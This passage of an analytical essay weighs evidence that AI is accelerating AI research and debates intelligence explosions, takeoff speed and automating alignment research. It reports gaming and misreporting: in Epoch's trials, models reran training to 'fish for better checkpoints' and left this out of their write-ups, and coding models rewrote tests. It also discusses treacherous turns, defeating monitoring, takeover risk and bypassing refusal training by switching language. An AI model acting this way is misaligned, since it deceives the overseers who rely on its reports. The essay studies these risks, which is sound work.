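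The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

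The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

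METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. It tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up over the next year. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it might help competitors.

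The public evidence would be weaker if it excluded unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that the released models alone could support the view that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Adding the latest internal models makes that view hard to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. This matters because a single jump could come from one good idea or one unusually large model, whereas a self-improvement loop should produce a lasting change of pace. The data that best distinguish the two therefore come from systems the public cannot use, roughly as one would expect from the boxed scenario.

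Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her argument has three steps:

1. Capability grows through better software and through more computing power. AI has sped up only the software part, so that part must have accelerated by more than a factor of two. If both parts used to contribute equally, software progress must now be three times as fast. If software contributed twice as much as computing power, it must be 2.5 times as fast.
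2. Software progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three for software, which means four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough final figure is ten times.

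Tenfold labour here means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day. This is worth more than nine extra colleagues, since a team of ten rarely does ten times as much as one person. Cotra notes that her figure is close to the roughly twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report from internal models. Those reports have the weaknesses METR described in May, and her figure depends on assuming that labour and experiments matter equally, so the agreement only mildly supports either figure. If the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

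Anthropic has a formal threshold for this kind of change. It is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. The company recently told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

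### Can AI do a whole research project?

All these figures come from companies where people still choose what to work on. To close the loop, AI would have to make those choices too, and the evidence on whether it can is less favourable to the scenario.

Anthropic tested this kind of judgement on 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn in a session between January and March 2026. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. The test shows improvement between models on the same difficult cases, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic chose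 moments when the researcher was known to have done poorly.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a harder test by Epoch AI. Epoch chose a recent human invention that the models could not have read about, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method and 3,000 hours of processor time each, without internet access, and asked them to invent something better. The models had to come up with the ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide when to stop.

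Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. After Epoch adjusted for this and excluded out-of-scope improvements, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models reported more success than they had. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model), but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up didn't mention them. Somebody at the company would have to check every result, which would use up some of the time automation was supposed to save.

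Newer models did better, but on an easier task. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it had probably seen in training. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to implement the technique but gave up after several bad results. No model matched the human result in any of these trials, even when Epoch gave Fable 5 the original paper. So the models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one. These trials cover only one invention, and Owen and Bye note that recent models score far higher than models of a year ago would have.

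Kirgis and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published, then asked those researchers to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both papers. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, failed in the same ways with different supporting software. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the work came from CRUX, a Princeton evaluation project whose members recorded their predictions before the runs. Researchers may be hard on rival work on their own question, and two questions is a very small sample. But the method tests whether an expert would accept the work, which an automatic grader cannot do.

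The need for checking already affects companies. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so they now build tools to keep track of the agents. If agents' reports are as unreliable as the ones Epoch received, adding more agents will not help much until people or other AI systems can check the reports faster.

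### What researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to progress from coding assistants to independent developers, but their predictions diverged after that. Researchers at leading companies took explosive growth more seriously than academics. Almost all favoured more transparency, but they were split on whether governments should set "red lines" that developers must not cross.

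These numbers are weak evidence about the profession as a whole. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only one in seven agreed to take part. They found seven participants by searching for publications on self-improvement and related subjects, and ten through recommendations and personal contacts. The nine academics included five PhD students. The division between company and university researchers is also hard to interpret. Company researchers have seen more of the evidence, but they may have joined because they already believed in rapid progress.

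The participants also discussed whether companies would release models capable of doing AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep them in-house and a fifth expected public release. One argued that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries, which would make selling access a waste. A start-up founder thought investors would force companies to release their models, since those that have to raise billions every year need growing revenue.

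The interviews predate most of the evidence described here. One company researcher imagined a future tool that would add "5x" to their coding speed. Within a year, engineers at Anthropic were merging eight times as much code.

On 28 September 2026, Chan and others made the most prominent case for taking an explosion seriously. They argue that a few thousand people work on the most advanced AI, and that copies of an automated researcher could add the equivalent of millions more. In their view, preliminary evidence suggests that the resulting feedback loop could overcome both diminishing returns and the tasks that are hardest to automate. They want governments to place auditors inside the leading companies, require those companies to report how far they have automated research, and consider a speed limit on the growth of capabilities.

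The authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, who did much of the early work on modern machine learning, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Anthropic's Jack Clark also signed. Their support shows the idea is no longer confined to the futurists Conitzer met in 2017. Pachocki and Clark also have data that outsiders lack. But the paper says only that an explosion could happen, and its comparison with millions of researchers covers only the supply of labour, not the computing power their experiments would need.

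Christiano told Patel that superintelligence had a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if nobody slowed down, which means he thinks it probably won't arrive by November 2027 even then. He put the risk of AI taking over in that time closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers pressed ahead without precautions that slowed them down. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. His forecast is bolder than most, though he gives considerably less weight to rapid progress than Cotra's naive extrapolation, which puts superintelligence within the same year.

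### The sceptical case from 2025

A year earlier, El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, found no empirical support for an intelligence explosion. He argued that in the sixty years since Good's paper, nobody had observed AI improving itself in a sustained way without human direction. Experiments had produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off. People had invented every major new design, and progress had followed smooth trends with no sign of acceleration.

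The last of these claims is now out of date. METR's best estimate is that progress at Anthropic nearly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI. Anthropic says the length of software tasks that AI can complete reliably now doubles about every four months, where it used to take seven. El Louadi's paper is dated 30 November 2025, only weeks after the period in which METR says the acceleration began, so he could hardly have seen it in published data.

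He also pointed out that annual research spending had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI, had fallen from 16.1 points to 3.6. This was weak evidence even then, because the best models were nearing the maximum score and their gains had to shrink however fast they were improving.

His claim that people control every stage of development is partly out of date. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, given only a fairly vague instruction, carried out post-training (the later stage that shapes how a model behaves) for a smaller model called Luna. Because Luna is the weaker model, this was not a step in recursive self-improvement. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI judged that none of the models in that family reached its "High" threshold for self-improvement.

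El Louadi's central observation still holds, since no company has reported a system that designs and builds a better successor by itself. Epoch's results are also consistent with his point that the major inventions come from people. But he goes too far when he treats sixty years without an explosion as a reason to doubt that one is near. For nearly all of that time, no AI could do useful AI research, so the loop could not start.

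### What this means for r

The returns to software research, r, determine whether progress keeps accelerating once AI does all the research, if hardware stays fixed. At Anthropic, AI's share of the research and the amount of hardware are both growing, which can speed up progress even when r is below 1. When AI goes from leading 1% of the work to leading 26%, it frees people to work on the rest, and the company gains again as that share reaches 50% and then 90%. The acceleration from handing over work ends once AI leads all of it.

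Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that he is now much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research completely, but only moderately more confident that an explosion will follow. He divides the loop into three links: better models provide more research labour, more labour produces more effective research, and more effective research produces better models.

The evidence is strongest for the first link, since a moderate improvement in models greatly increased the labour they provided. On the second link, Davidson thinks METR's result rules out the view that labour hardly matters without more computing power, because progress accelerated even though growth in computing power did not. But a shortage of experiments could still slow progress later, particularly if some of the best algorithms work only at scales the company has not yet reached. The third link looks slightly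 stronger than he had thought, because some of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort.

Suppose AI has multiplied research labour by ten and software progress is 2.5 times faster. If we ignore the ideas already used up, λ, the exponent for research effort, is about 0.4, because 10^0.4 is about 2.5. r is λ divided by β, which measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.25, r is 1.6 and the loop accelerates, but if β is 0.5, r is 0.8 and it slows down. We cannot determine β from a single year in which labour, hardware and AI's share of the work all increased. Cotra also derived the tenfold figure by assuming how much labour matters, so it is not an independent measurement.

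Davidson thinks it "could go either way". A developer could test this better by holding its computing power constant for several months while AI did nearly all the research, then checking whether each improvement took more or less time than the last. No company has a commercial reason to do that, and according to Anthropic's own figures, none of its research yet runs without people.

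## Does the focus depend on an intelligence explosion?

Nobody can yet tell whether the software feedback loop will speed up or slow down, so it matters how much of the case for planning around superintelligence depends on it speeding up. If the whole case does, a value of r slightly below 1 would undo it. Several critics have argued something close to this, though they often reject other assumptions rather than the explosion itself. Some doubt that a very capable system will appear in a world with little other AI, and others doubt that any one system will matter so much more than the rest.

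### A world already full of AI

*How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel, 2018) describes older writing on AI risk as having a standard disaster story. A single system suddenly becomes far more capable than any other system or person. Researchers then give it a simple goal, which it pursues in ways they never intended. Ben Garfinkel, who studied AI governance at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, saw no clear reason to expect such a jump. He also thought the story had events in the wrong order, because machine-learning developers usually choose the feedback first and the system becomes capable as it trains on that feedback.

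Two years later, Garfinkel said in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) that such stories contain two jumps. One is from a human-level system to superintelligence, which people had discussed extensively. The other is from a world where AI matters little to one with a single machine about as clever as a person in most respects, in perhaps a day or a month. Garfinkel called this the "brain in a box" picture and complained that writers tended to assume it without argument.

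He sketched a smoother alternative, in which AI takes over more of people's tasks each year and individual systems gradually become more general and more independent. By the time one of them can do everything a person can, it may have been better than people at most of those things for some time. For example, it could program far better than any human while it was still poor at choosing experiments. The boxed scenario starts with a system of roughly human ability, but on this account there may never be one.

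Garfinkel expected research to change in the same way. Producing a new computer chip involves many jobs, from designing the circuits to finding materials and building the factory. AI would take over more of these jobs each year, with no single year in which science went from manual to automated. Anthropic's figures roughly fit this pattern, since Claude went from leading about 1% of the company's AI research to about 26%. But that took five months, so gradual change can still leave people very little time.

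Garfinkel argued that smooth progress should help people prepare, because they can extrapolate from a trend. Computers, for example, don't become 10,000 times faster overnight. He admitted that foresight doesn't guarantee action, citing climate change. He also argued that people should see small failures before large ones. If companies were already using advanced AI throughout the economy and it had a fundamental safety flaw, somebody would probably have noticed.

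Howie Lempel, the interviewer, objected that a clever enough system would hide its flaws until it no longer needed to. Garfinkel answered that methods that produce skilful deception should produce clumsy deception first. He recalled a simulated robotic gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object, so that it seemed to be handling the object when it wasn't. The example supports his view that there would be early warning, because researchers did catch the trick. But the gripper had found a position that earned the reward without planning to deceive anyone, so researchers could learn from it that their grader was flawed, but little about a system that reasons about its grader.

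Garfinkel still wanted the field to grow. He objected that donors were spending millions and people were changing careers because of arguments that few sceptics had examined point by point.

### A gradual takeoff can still be short

Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that we should expect smooth AI progress because a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself. Somebody will therefore build a slightly worse AGI before anyone builds the real one, and it will already have changed the world a great deal by the time the real one arrives.

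Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, while at 3% a year it takes about 23 years. So this takeoff is slow only compared with an even faster one. He expected it to last just a few years, during which people could easily fail if they had not prepared.

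People who expect a fast takeoff often point to chimpanzees, which have no science or industry even though their brains are much like ours. If a modest biological change made that difference, a modest change to an AI might have a similarly large effect. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for the ability to make technology. AI developers try to make every system as useful as they can, so they are unlikely to leave a huge, easy improvement until late in development.

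Christiano also wrote that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner, because the weaker systems matter too. Yudkowsky called this framing "disingenuous" in his 2021 comments on the essay. Their views were closer than the argument suggests, since Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

By November 2026 he was giving the same odds to superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. If that happened and the economy responded at once, output might double in one year without a four-year doubling first, which would make his 2018 prediction wrong. He would still have his reasons for working on alignment, because he already had them when he expected gradual progress.

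### Many services in place of one agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questioned whether advanced AI would be a single machine and proposed thinking of it as a growing collection of services. Vinge had rejected K. Eric Drexler's earlier plan for confining superhuman machines. Drexler's main example of a service is translation. An excellent translator might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but its task would still be to take in one text and produce another. It would not need a plan for the future of the world, or the machinery to develop one.

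Developing new services is itself a service that AI can increasingly provide, so Drexler expected recursive improvement to happen across many tools and teams rather than inside one agent that rewrites itself. He thought this was the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, and that self-transforming agents would be harder to build and offer little that the services did not. By the time anyone could build one, the world might already have superintelligent security services able to contain it.

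Drexler accepted the classic story's claim that AI might improve explosively, but denied that the result had to be an agent with its own aims. A treacherous turn requires a system that behaves well now for the sake of something it will do later, and a translator that starts afresh with each text has no future actions to plan for. Drexler still saw dangers in such services, including criminal use and addictive products, and warned that they could help somebody build a dangerous agent.

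He also argued that people could supervise such a process without slowing it much. Basic research on algorithms could run quickly with little human guidance, while people gave close attention to the finished applications. This division seems less reassuring if a misaligned system might tamper with its successors, because it would do so during the research, the stage with little human guidance.

Drexler had some evidence for specialisation in 2019. As Garfinkel explained to Lempel and colleagues, it was easier at the time to build a program that played one Atari game well than one that played them all. Since then, developers have done best with general models. Anthropic uses Claude to write code, run experiments and grade the results, and companies compete to sell agents that work for days on a customer's behalf.

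Drexler wrote in 2023 that his abstract model still fitted reality quite well, though language models had developed in ways he had not anticipated. He has a point about how the work is organised, since Anthropic has one automated system check the decisions of others before they act, much as he recommended. But if both systems are versions of the same general model, they may share flaws, so separating them gives less protection than separating two unrelated programs would.

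### One shot or several?

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. According to *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier's review for the magazine Asterisk, the book's conclusion depends on a rapid takeoff, though its introduction devotes two sentences to the subject. Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity gets only one shot at the real test. Collier replies that having one shot makes failure nearly certain only if today's AI is so unlike superintelligence that studying it can teach people nothing. She argues that if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, people will have more than one shot.

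Collier also worries about superintelligence. She objected that different stories about takeoff support different research and policies, and that the book does not defend its own story. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the abilities of a village idiot and those of Einstein. Collier wrote that people have in fact had plenty of time to study systems in between.

Max Harms, who works on technical alignment, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the argument does not need an intelligence explosion. The AIs in the book's disaster story cannot improve themselves much, and they become vastly superintelligent only after people have lost power. Harms compared the problem to deflecting an asteroid that astronomers notice late. Engineers already have spacecraft and know much that would help, but they get only one attempt.

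On this view, gradual progress lets people fail with weaker AI and learn from it, which Harms thought valuable enough to justify going slowly. But they would be failing at "related goals that are likely easier". Someone who has stopped a weak system from taking over still has no experience with one that is strong enough to succeed. Harms added that continuous progress need not be slow. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast scenario, extended existing trends and arrived at an intelligence explosion.

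Clara Collier conceded part of this in the comments. In earlier drafts she had tried to distinguish an intelligence explosion from a fast takeoff and from a radical discontinuity, but she then chose the most extreme wording, which she agreed was inaccurate. Her review now has "fast takeoff" where Harms's quotation from it has "an intelligence explosion". She still maintained that the book's argument requires a radical discontinuity between the first AGI and the systems before it.

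Her evidence was the book's story, in which engineers let an AI called Sable think for sixteen hours overnight and it works out how to escape. Another commenter corrected some details: earlier models in the story had already had similar thoughts, and Sable's way of reasoning, which people could not read, came from the engineers. A third commenter pointed out that her objection still holds, because Sable does develop a new way of thinking that makes it more capable and defeats the company's monitoring on the same night.

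Collier then questioned whether superintelligence brings the power to take over, which depends on the AI and on what it is up against. In her view, there may be a wide range of capability in which AI surpasses human experts but still cannot seize power alone. For example, biologists had told her that the kind of bioengineering in these stories would take many rounds of real experiments, which a cleverer designer could not skip. The outcome in that range would depend on how people, and the other AIs working with them, responded.

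The two disagreed less by the end. Collier said she would accept that building superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone, and Harms agreed that the book does not show that this outcome is certain. A high chance is reason enough to work on alignment, though the book's claim that no research plan can succeed in time and only a halt will do depends more on certainty.

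### If there is no decisive system

Another commenter went further than Collier and denied that there would be any single system that developers had to get right. The commenter compared AI to a programme of genetic engineering that makes each generation of people a little more able. Eventually these people would surpass everyone else in every way, but no laboratory would have created "the superhuman". They would take over companies and governments through ordinary promotion. AI might similarly gain control in waves, with developers correcting each release after seeing how the last one failed.

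The three positions differ over separate premises:

| Premise | Harms | Collier | The commenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some AI will be able to take control for good if it is misaligned | Yes, one system or several | Perhaps, depending on the defences it meets | Not in a single decisive step |
| People cannot learn from a failure with that AI | Yes | Yes, if such an AI exists | The case does not arise |
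| What people learn from weaker AI will not be enough | Probably, because the problem is so hard | Only if there is a large discontinuity | No, because fixes carry over |

The first two premises are enough to establish that there is a first critical try, and neither involves speed, so Harms is right that continuity alone cannot turn one try into several. The third premise, which makes failure likely, depends heavily on speed. Some of the dispute is about the word "shot", which Harms reserves for attempts on an AI that could win and Collier uses for any attempt that teaches people something relevant.

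Gradual progress helps developers fix only the flaws that show up in weaker systems. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an alignment method has 20 flaws, 18 of which show up in weaker systems, and that developers fix half of the remaining visible flaws in each generation. If takeoff leaves time for one generation, 9 visible flaws and the 2 hidden ones remain when AI becomes unstoppable. After five generations, the expected number of visible flaws is below one, but the 2 hidden ones remain. Collier's hope depends on the visible flaws being most of the danger. The treacherous turn, at least in its skilful form, would be a hidden flaw, and nobody can know how many hidden flaws there are before they appear.

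In the commenter's picture, people hand over control a little at a time, so no single release has to be perfect, but they may still pass a point after which they cannot take control back. One reply was that this point could come well before anyone notices a takeover. Another was that a critical try is defined by the loss of control, however many systems are involved. Gradual transfer removes the need to align one machine on one particular day, but people must instead keep correcting many machines while they still can, which requires them to notice when they are losing that ability.

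### Sudden superintelligence without an explosion

Byrnes's views are nearly the opposite of Drexler's. He expects a single system to become superintelligent very suddenly, and does not think this requires recursive self-improvement. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance assume language models will develop smoothly into superintelligence. Byrnes thinks language models never will, and that superintelligence will come from a different kind of algorithm that nobody has found yet.

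Byrnes's evidence is the human brain. The cortex consists of about a hundred million similar units and seems to run much the same learning algorithm throughout. The design has to fit in a fairly small genome, and it changed little between chimpanzees and people. Yet it was enough for people to invent farming, science and rockets. He infers that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core". Language models get their abilities mainly by imitating human text, which makes them useful quickly but ties them to what people already know. The new kind of AI would have to work things out for itself, so for a long time language models would do almost everything better.

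Byrnes expects that once it began to look impressive, only 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate it from superintelligence, at most what fifteen people could do in two years. *AI 2027* puts the corresponding figure in the millions. Byrnes thinks the computing power of one gaming graphics card might be enough to train a human-level system, so tens of thousands of groups could train one, and monitoring the largest data centres would help only slightly.

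A formula of Bostrom's shows how Byrnes reaches a fast takeoff by a different route:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. People who expect an explosion from language models think recalcitrance is high and rising, but automated researchers will make optimisation power rise even faster. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be low all the way from the first impressive result to superintelligence, so a small team could get from one to the other without extra help. AI would become good at AI research along the way, but that would only shorten an already short period.

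Under these conditions, the developer would probably never deploy a weaker version. A small project with low computing costs doesn't much need early revenue, and an engineer could achieve more by improving the system than by preparing it for customers. Byrnes doubts the developer would use it much internally either. So the superintelligence he describes would still be boxed when it arrived, though mostly because its developers were still testing it.

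Other researchers have objected to nearly every step. The most detailed reply accepts that a new kind of AI may appear but argues that a weak, inefficient form will come first. Developers would run it on an enormous cluster, probably combined with language models, and it would automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Byrnes compares the new AI to AlphaZero, which needed little extra work to go from skilled human play to far beyond it. The reply estimates that this stretch, about 5.5 standard deviations of human ability, took AlphaZero 30 to 300 times more computing power. It expects progress around the top human level to be slower in general, at about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computing power, so the same stretch would take nearly 40,000 times more.

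A second objection is that evolution can only keep changes that are useful at the time. If the brain's algorithm contains twenty innovations, for example, each should have helped without the later ones, so researchers who had found half of them should already have something worth using. Byrnes answered that a half-finished brain-like AI might work but be worse than a language model, and so go almost unnoticed. A similar point in the same discussion was that modern steam engines evolved from cruder ones that worked, but someone copying a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

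Byrnes has changed his mind on details since then. In a February 2026 interview he said he should not have predicted that language models would "plateau", since they can keep improving along some lines forever, as chess engines do. He also said that, if asked earlier to guess, he would probably have underestimated what coding agents could now do. But he still did not expect them to build up new concepts over many years as human societies have. In a note added to his essay in July 2026, he defended his estimate that the last stretch would take little research. He argued that the long series of improvements to language models comes largely from their dependence on data and computing power, a dependence that brain-like AI would not share.

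Byrnes's argument shows that superintelligence could arrive suddenly without an intelligence explosion, but it replaces one uncertain assumption with another that is harder to check. Researchers can measure how fast language models are improving, but Byrnes expects the decisive algorithm to look unimpressive until shortly before superintelligence arrives, so its absence today is no evidence against him. As language models take over more research, they also become more likely to find any such algorithm before a small team does. Byrnes doubts this, but if he is wrong, a large company that already had powerful AI would make the discovery, and his scenario would start to resemble the laboratory one.

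### What people did about the small failures

The brain-in-a-box picture describes the years since 2020 poorly. ChatGPT alone had 700 million weekly users by September 2025, according to Collier, so anyone who expected the public's first encounter with advanced AI to be with a superintelligence was wrong about language models. This is weaker evidence against Byrnes's scenario, which allows for language models being everywhere and users taking them for granted.

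Garfinkel's prediction about small failures has largely come true as well. Microsoft's Sydney chatbot threatened users and tried to break up a journalist's marriage. Other chatbots flattered people into depending on them, and coding models rewrote the tests they were supposed to pass. Garfinkel hoped that such failures would lead people to correct the methods behind them, but the record on this is mixed.

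Developers quickly fixed the kind of open hostility Sydney showed, and Collier calls it vanishingly rare today. But they did so without learning what had caused it, so they have little reason to expect the fix to hold in a very different system.

Other fixes worked less broadly than they seemed to. In late 2022, companies used English examples to train chatbots to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes. According to a passage in the book, quoted by one of Collier's opponents, users could still get around this training in 2024 by asking in Portuguese. The models still knew the recipe and had only learned when to withhold it. The companies had two years of public use to discover this.

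Cheating on tasks is the most worrying case, because it has outlasted several generations of models. It was already familiar in 2025, when a participant in the same discussion blamed it for the behaviour of both Claude and o3. A year later, models were still inflating their scores in Epoch AI's research trials. Collier had suggested that companies could solve this problem but were not prioritising it. Her opponent thought safeguards keep failing because the problem is hard, not because the people working on it are incompetent.

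Either explanation weakens the hope that visible failures will lead to correction. If the problem is hard, seeing it isn't enough to fix it. If companies lack the will, they may not prioritize a more dangerous version either until it harms them. Developers seem to correct failures fastest when customers can see them and dislike them. Sydney publicly embarrassed its maker, while a coding agent that overstates its results appears to have succeeded. Deception by a capable system would be neither obvious nor unpleasant to customers.

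Harms describes 2025 as a steady series of warning signs, none alarming enough to make developers change course. A gradual takeoff may still be safer than a sudden one. Outside researchers could study the cheating because companies had released the models, and the experiments on what o3 had learned from its grader gave them a way to measure part of the problem. In the brain-in-a-box picture, they would have had neither the models nor the measurements. But the experience of these years is much stronger evidence for what Garfinkel says about noticing failures than for what he says about correcting them.

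### Which reasons survive gradual progress

Some reasons for the focus do not depend on the pace of AI progress. People will want cures and cheap expert labour from superintelligence whether it takes five months or fifteen years to build, and they will need a safe way to get them. Yudkowsky's argument for a safety margin also still applies, although preparing for a rapid takeoff is harder to justify if it uses up effort that would do more good in the more likely case.

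Without an intelligence explosion, people would still face a first critical try, but they should be less likely to fail because they would have more practice, better tools and perhaps other AI systems able to resist a rogue one. If control passes gradually to many systems, the danger no longer comes from a single try. Researchers would then have to study how groups of AI systems behave as well as how to align one.

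The treacherous turn depends on a difference in strength, and a system can gain strength slowly. Gradual progress helps by letting researchers study clumsy attempts at such a turn, provided that training does not simply teach models to hide them better. The case for Soares's sharp left turn is weaker when progress is gradual. It requires a system's abilities to extend well beyond its training before anyone can adjust the methods that keep it in check, and slower progress gives people more chances to adjust them.

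If fifteen years separated AGI from superintelligence, the case for starting decades ahead would be much less urgent, because researchers could do much of the work after they had seen the systems in question, with AI to help them. The claim that the problem is neglected would also be weaker. Companies would have to sell and supervise many systems smarter than their customers before any of those systems became unstoppable, and would face at least some of the hard problems in the ordinary course of business.

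If progress is gradual and companies keep releasing what they build, superintelligence will not come as a surprise. People will already have seen systems somewhat like it, and one developer's first attempt will not settle everything. Researchers who chose their methods because they expected no useful warning would then need another reason for choosing them.

Even without an intelligence explosion, though, the gap between the first AGI and the first superintelligence might be a few years rather than fifteen. With r below 1, automating research could still bring two or three years' progress in the first year, and the gradual takeoff Christiano described would last only a few years.

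## Should alignment research work on weaker systems first?

If only a few years or months separate AGI from superintelligence, human researchers may not have time to solve alignment alone. A rival strategy is therefore to start with early transformative AI, roughly human-level AI that can greatly speed up research but is far short of superintelligence. Developers would make this AI safe and useful enough to do alignment research. Thousands of copies would then work out how to align a somewhat stronger system, which would help align the next, and so on up to superintelligence.

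People who favour working on weaker systems first mostly agree that somebody must eventually align superintelligence, but they think humans should work on something easier. Leike (2026) says in *Alignment is not solved* that people only need to build a model that matches them at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well. If humans could have worked out how to align superintelligence, a system of equal ability could do so too. Carlsmith adds in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that building such a system is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so anyone who could have aligned superintelligence directly could also build this system first, and would probably get there faster.

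That is a good argument about difficulty, but the plan also requires people to recognise when the automated researcher is good enough. Most of the dispute is about whether they can do this.

### From Superalignment to automated researchers

Paul Christiano argued in the 2010s that researchers should try to align systems built with existing machine-learning methods, since those methods might be enough for AGI. In 2018, Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed a way to supervise a system on questions too hard for people to judge, by breaking each question into easier ones. Jan Leike suggested in 2022 that the field should aim for a "minimum viable product", a start-up term for the simplest version of a product that does its job. In this case, it would be an AI that does alignment research as well as the best humans.

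A year later, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) made this a company programme. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, were to lead a team that would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of computing power to align superintelligence step by step. The team would also deliberately train some misaligned models to check that its methods detected them. OpenAI promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years.

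The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining staff of about 25. OpenAI said it would integrate the work more deeply into its research teams (Axios, 2024, *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*). Half a dozen people familiar with the team said that it never got close to the 20% of OpenAI's computing power it had been promised, and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). One said nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas. These events are evidence about OpenAI's priorities, but we can learn little from them about whether the plan could have worked.

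Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked with the team, defended the plan that year in *Superalignment*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He thought extensions of existing methods would probably be enough for systems somewhat more capable than people. He compared supervising these systems to a smart high-school student supervising someone with a doctorate. He thought supervising a true superintelligence would be more like a first-grader supervising that person, so millions of automated researchers would have to solve the rest of the problem.

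This second stage frightened Aschenbrenner because he expected it to happen during an intelligence explosion. A decade or more of advances in machine learning might take less than a year, and the resulting system might have a new design and no longer reason in readable English. To decide whether to continue, staff would have to rely on safety scores they didn't really understand, reported by systems they didn't fully trust. So if takeoff is fast, a plan to work on weaker systems first still has to succeed within the boxed scenario.

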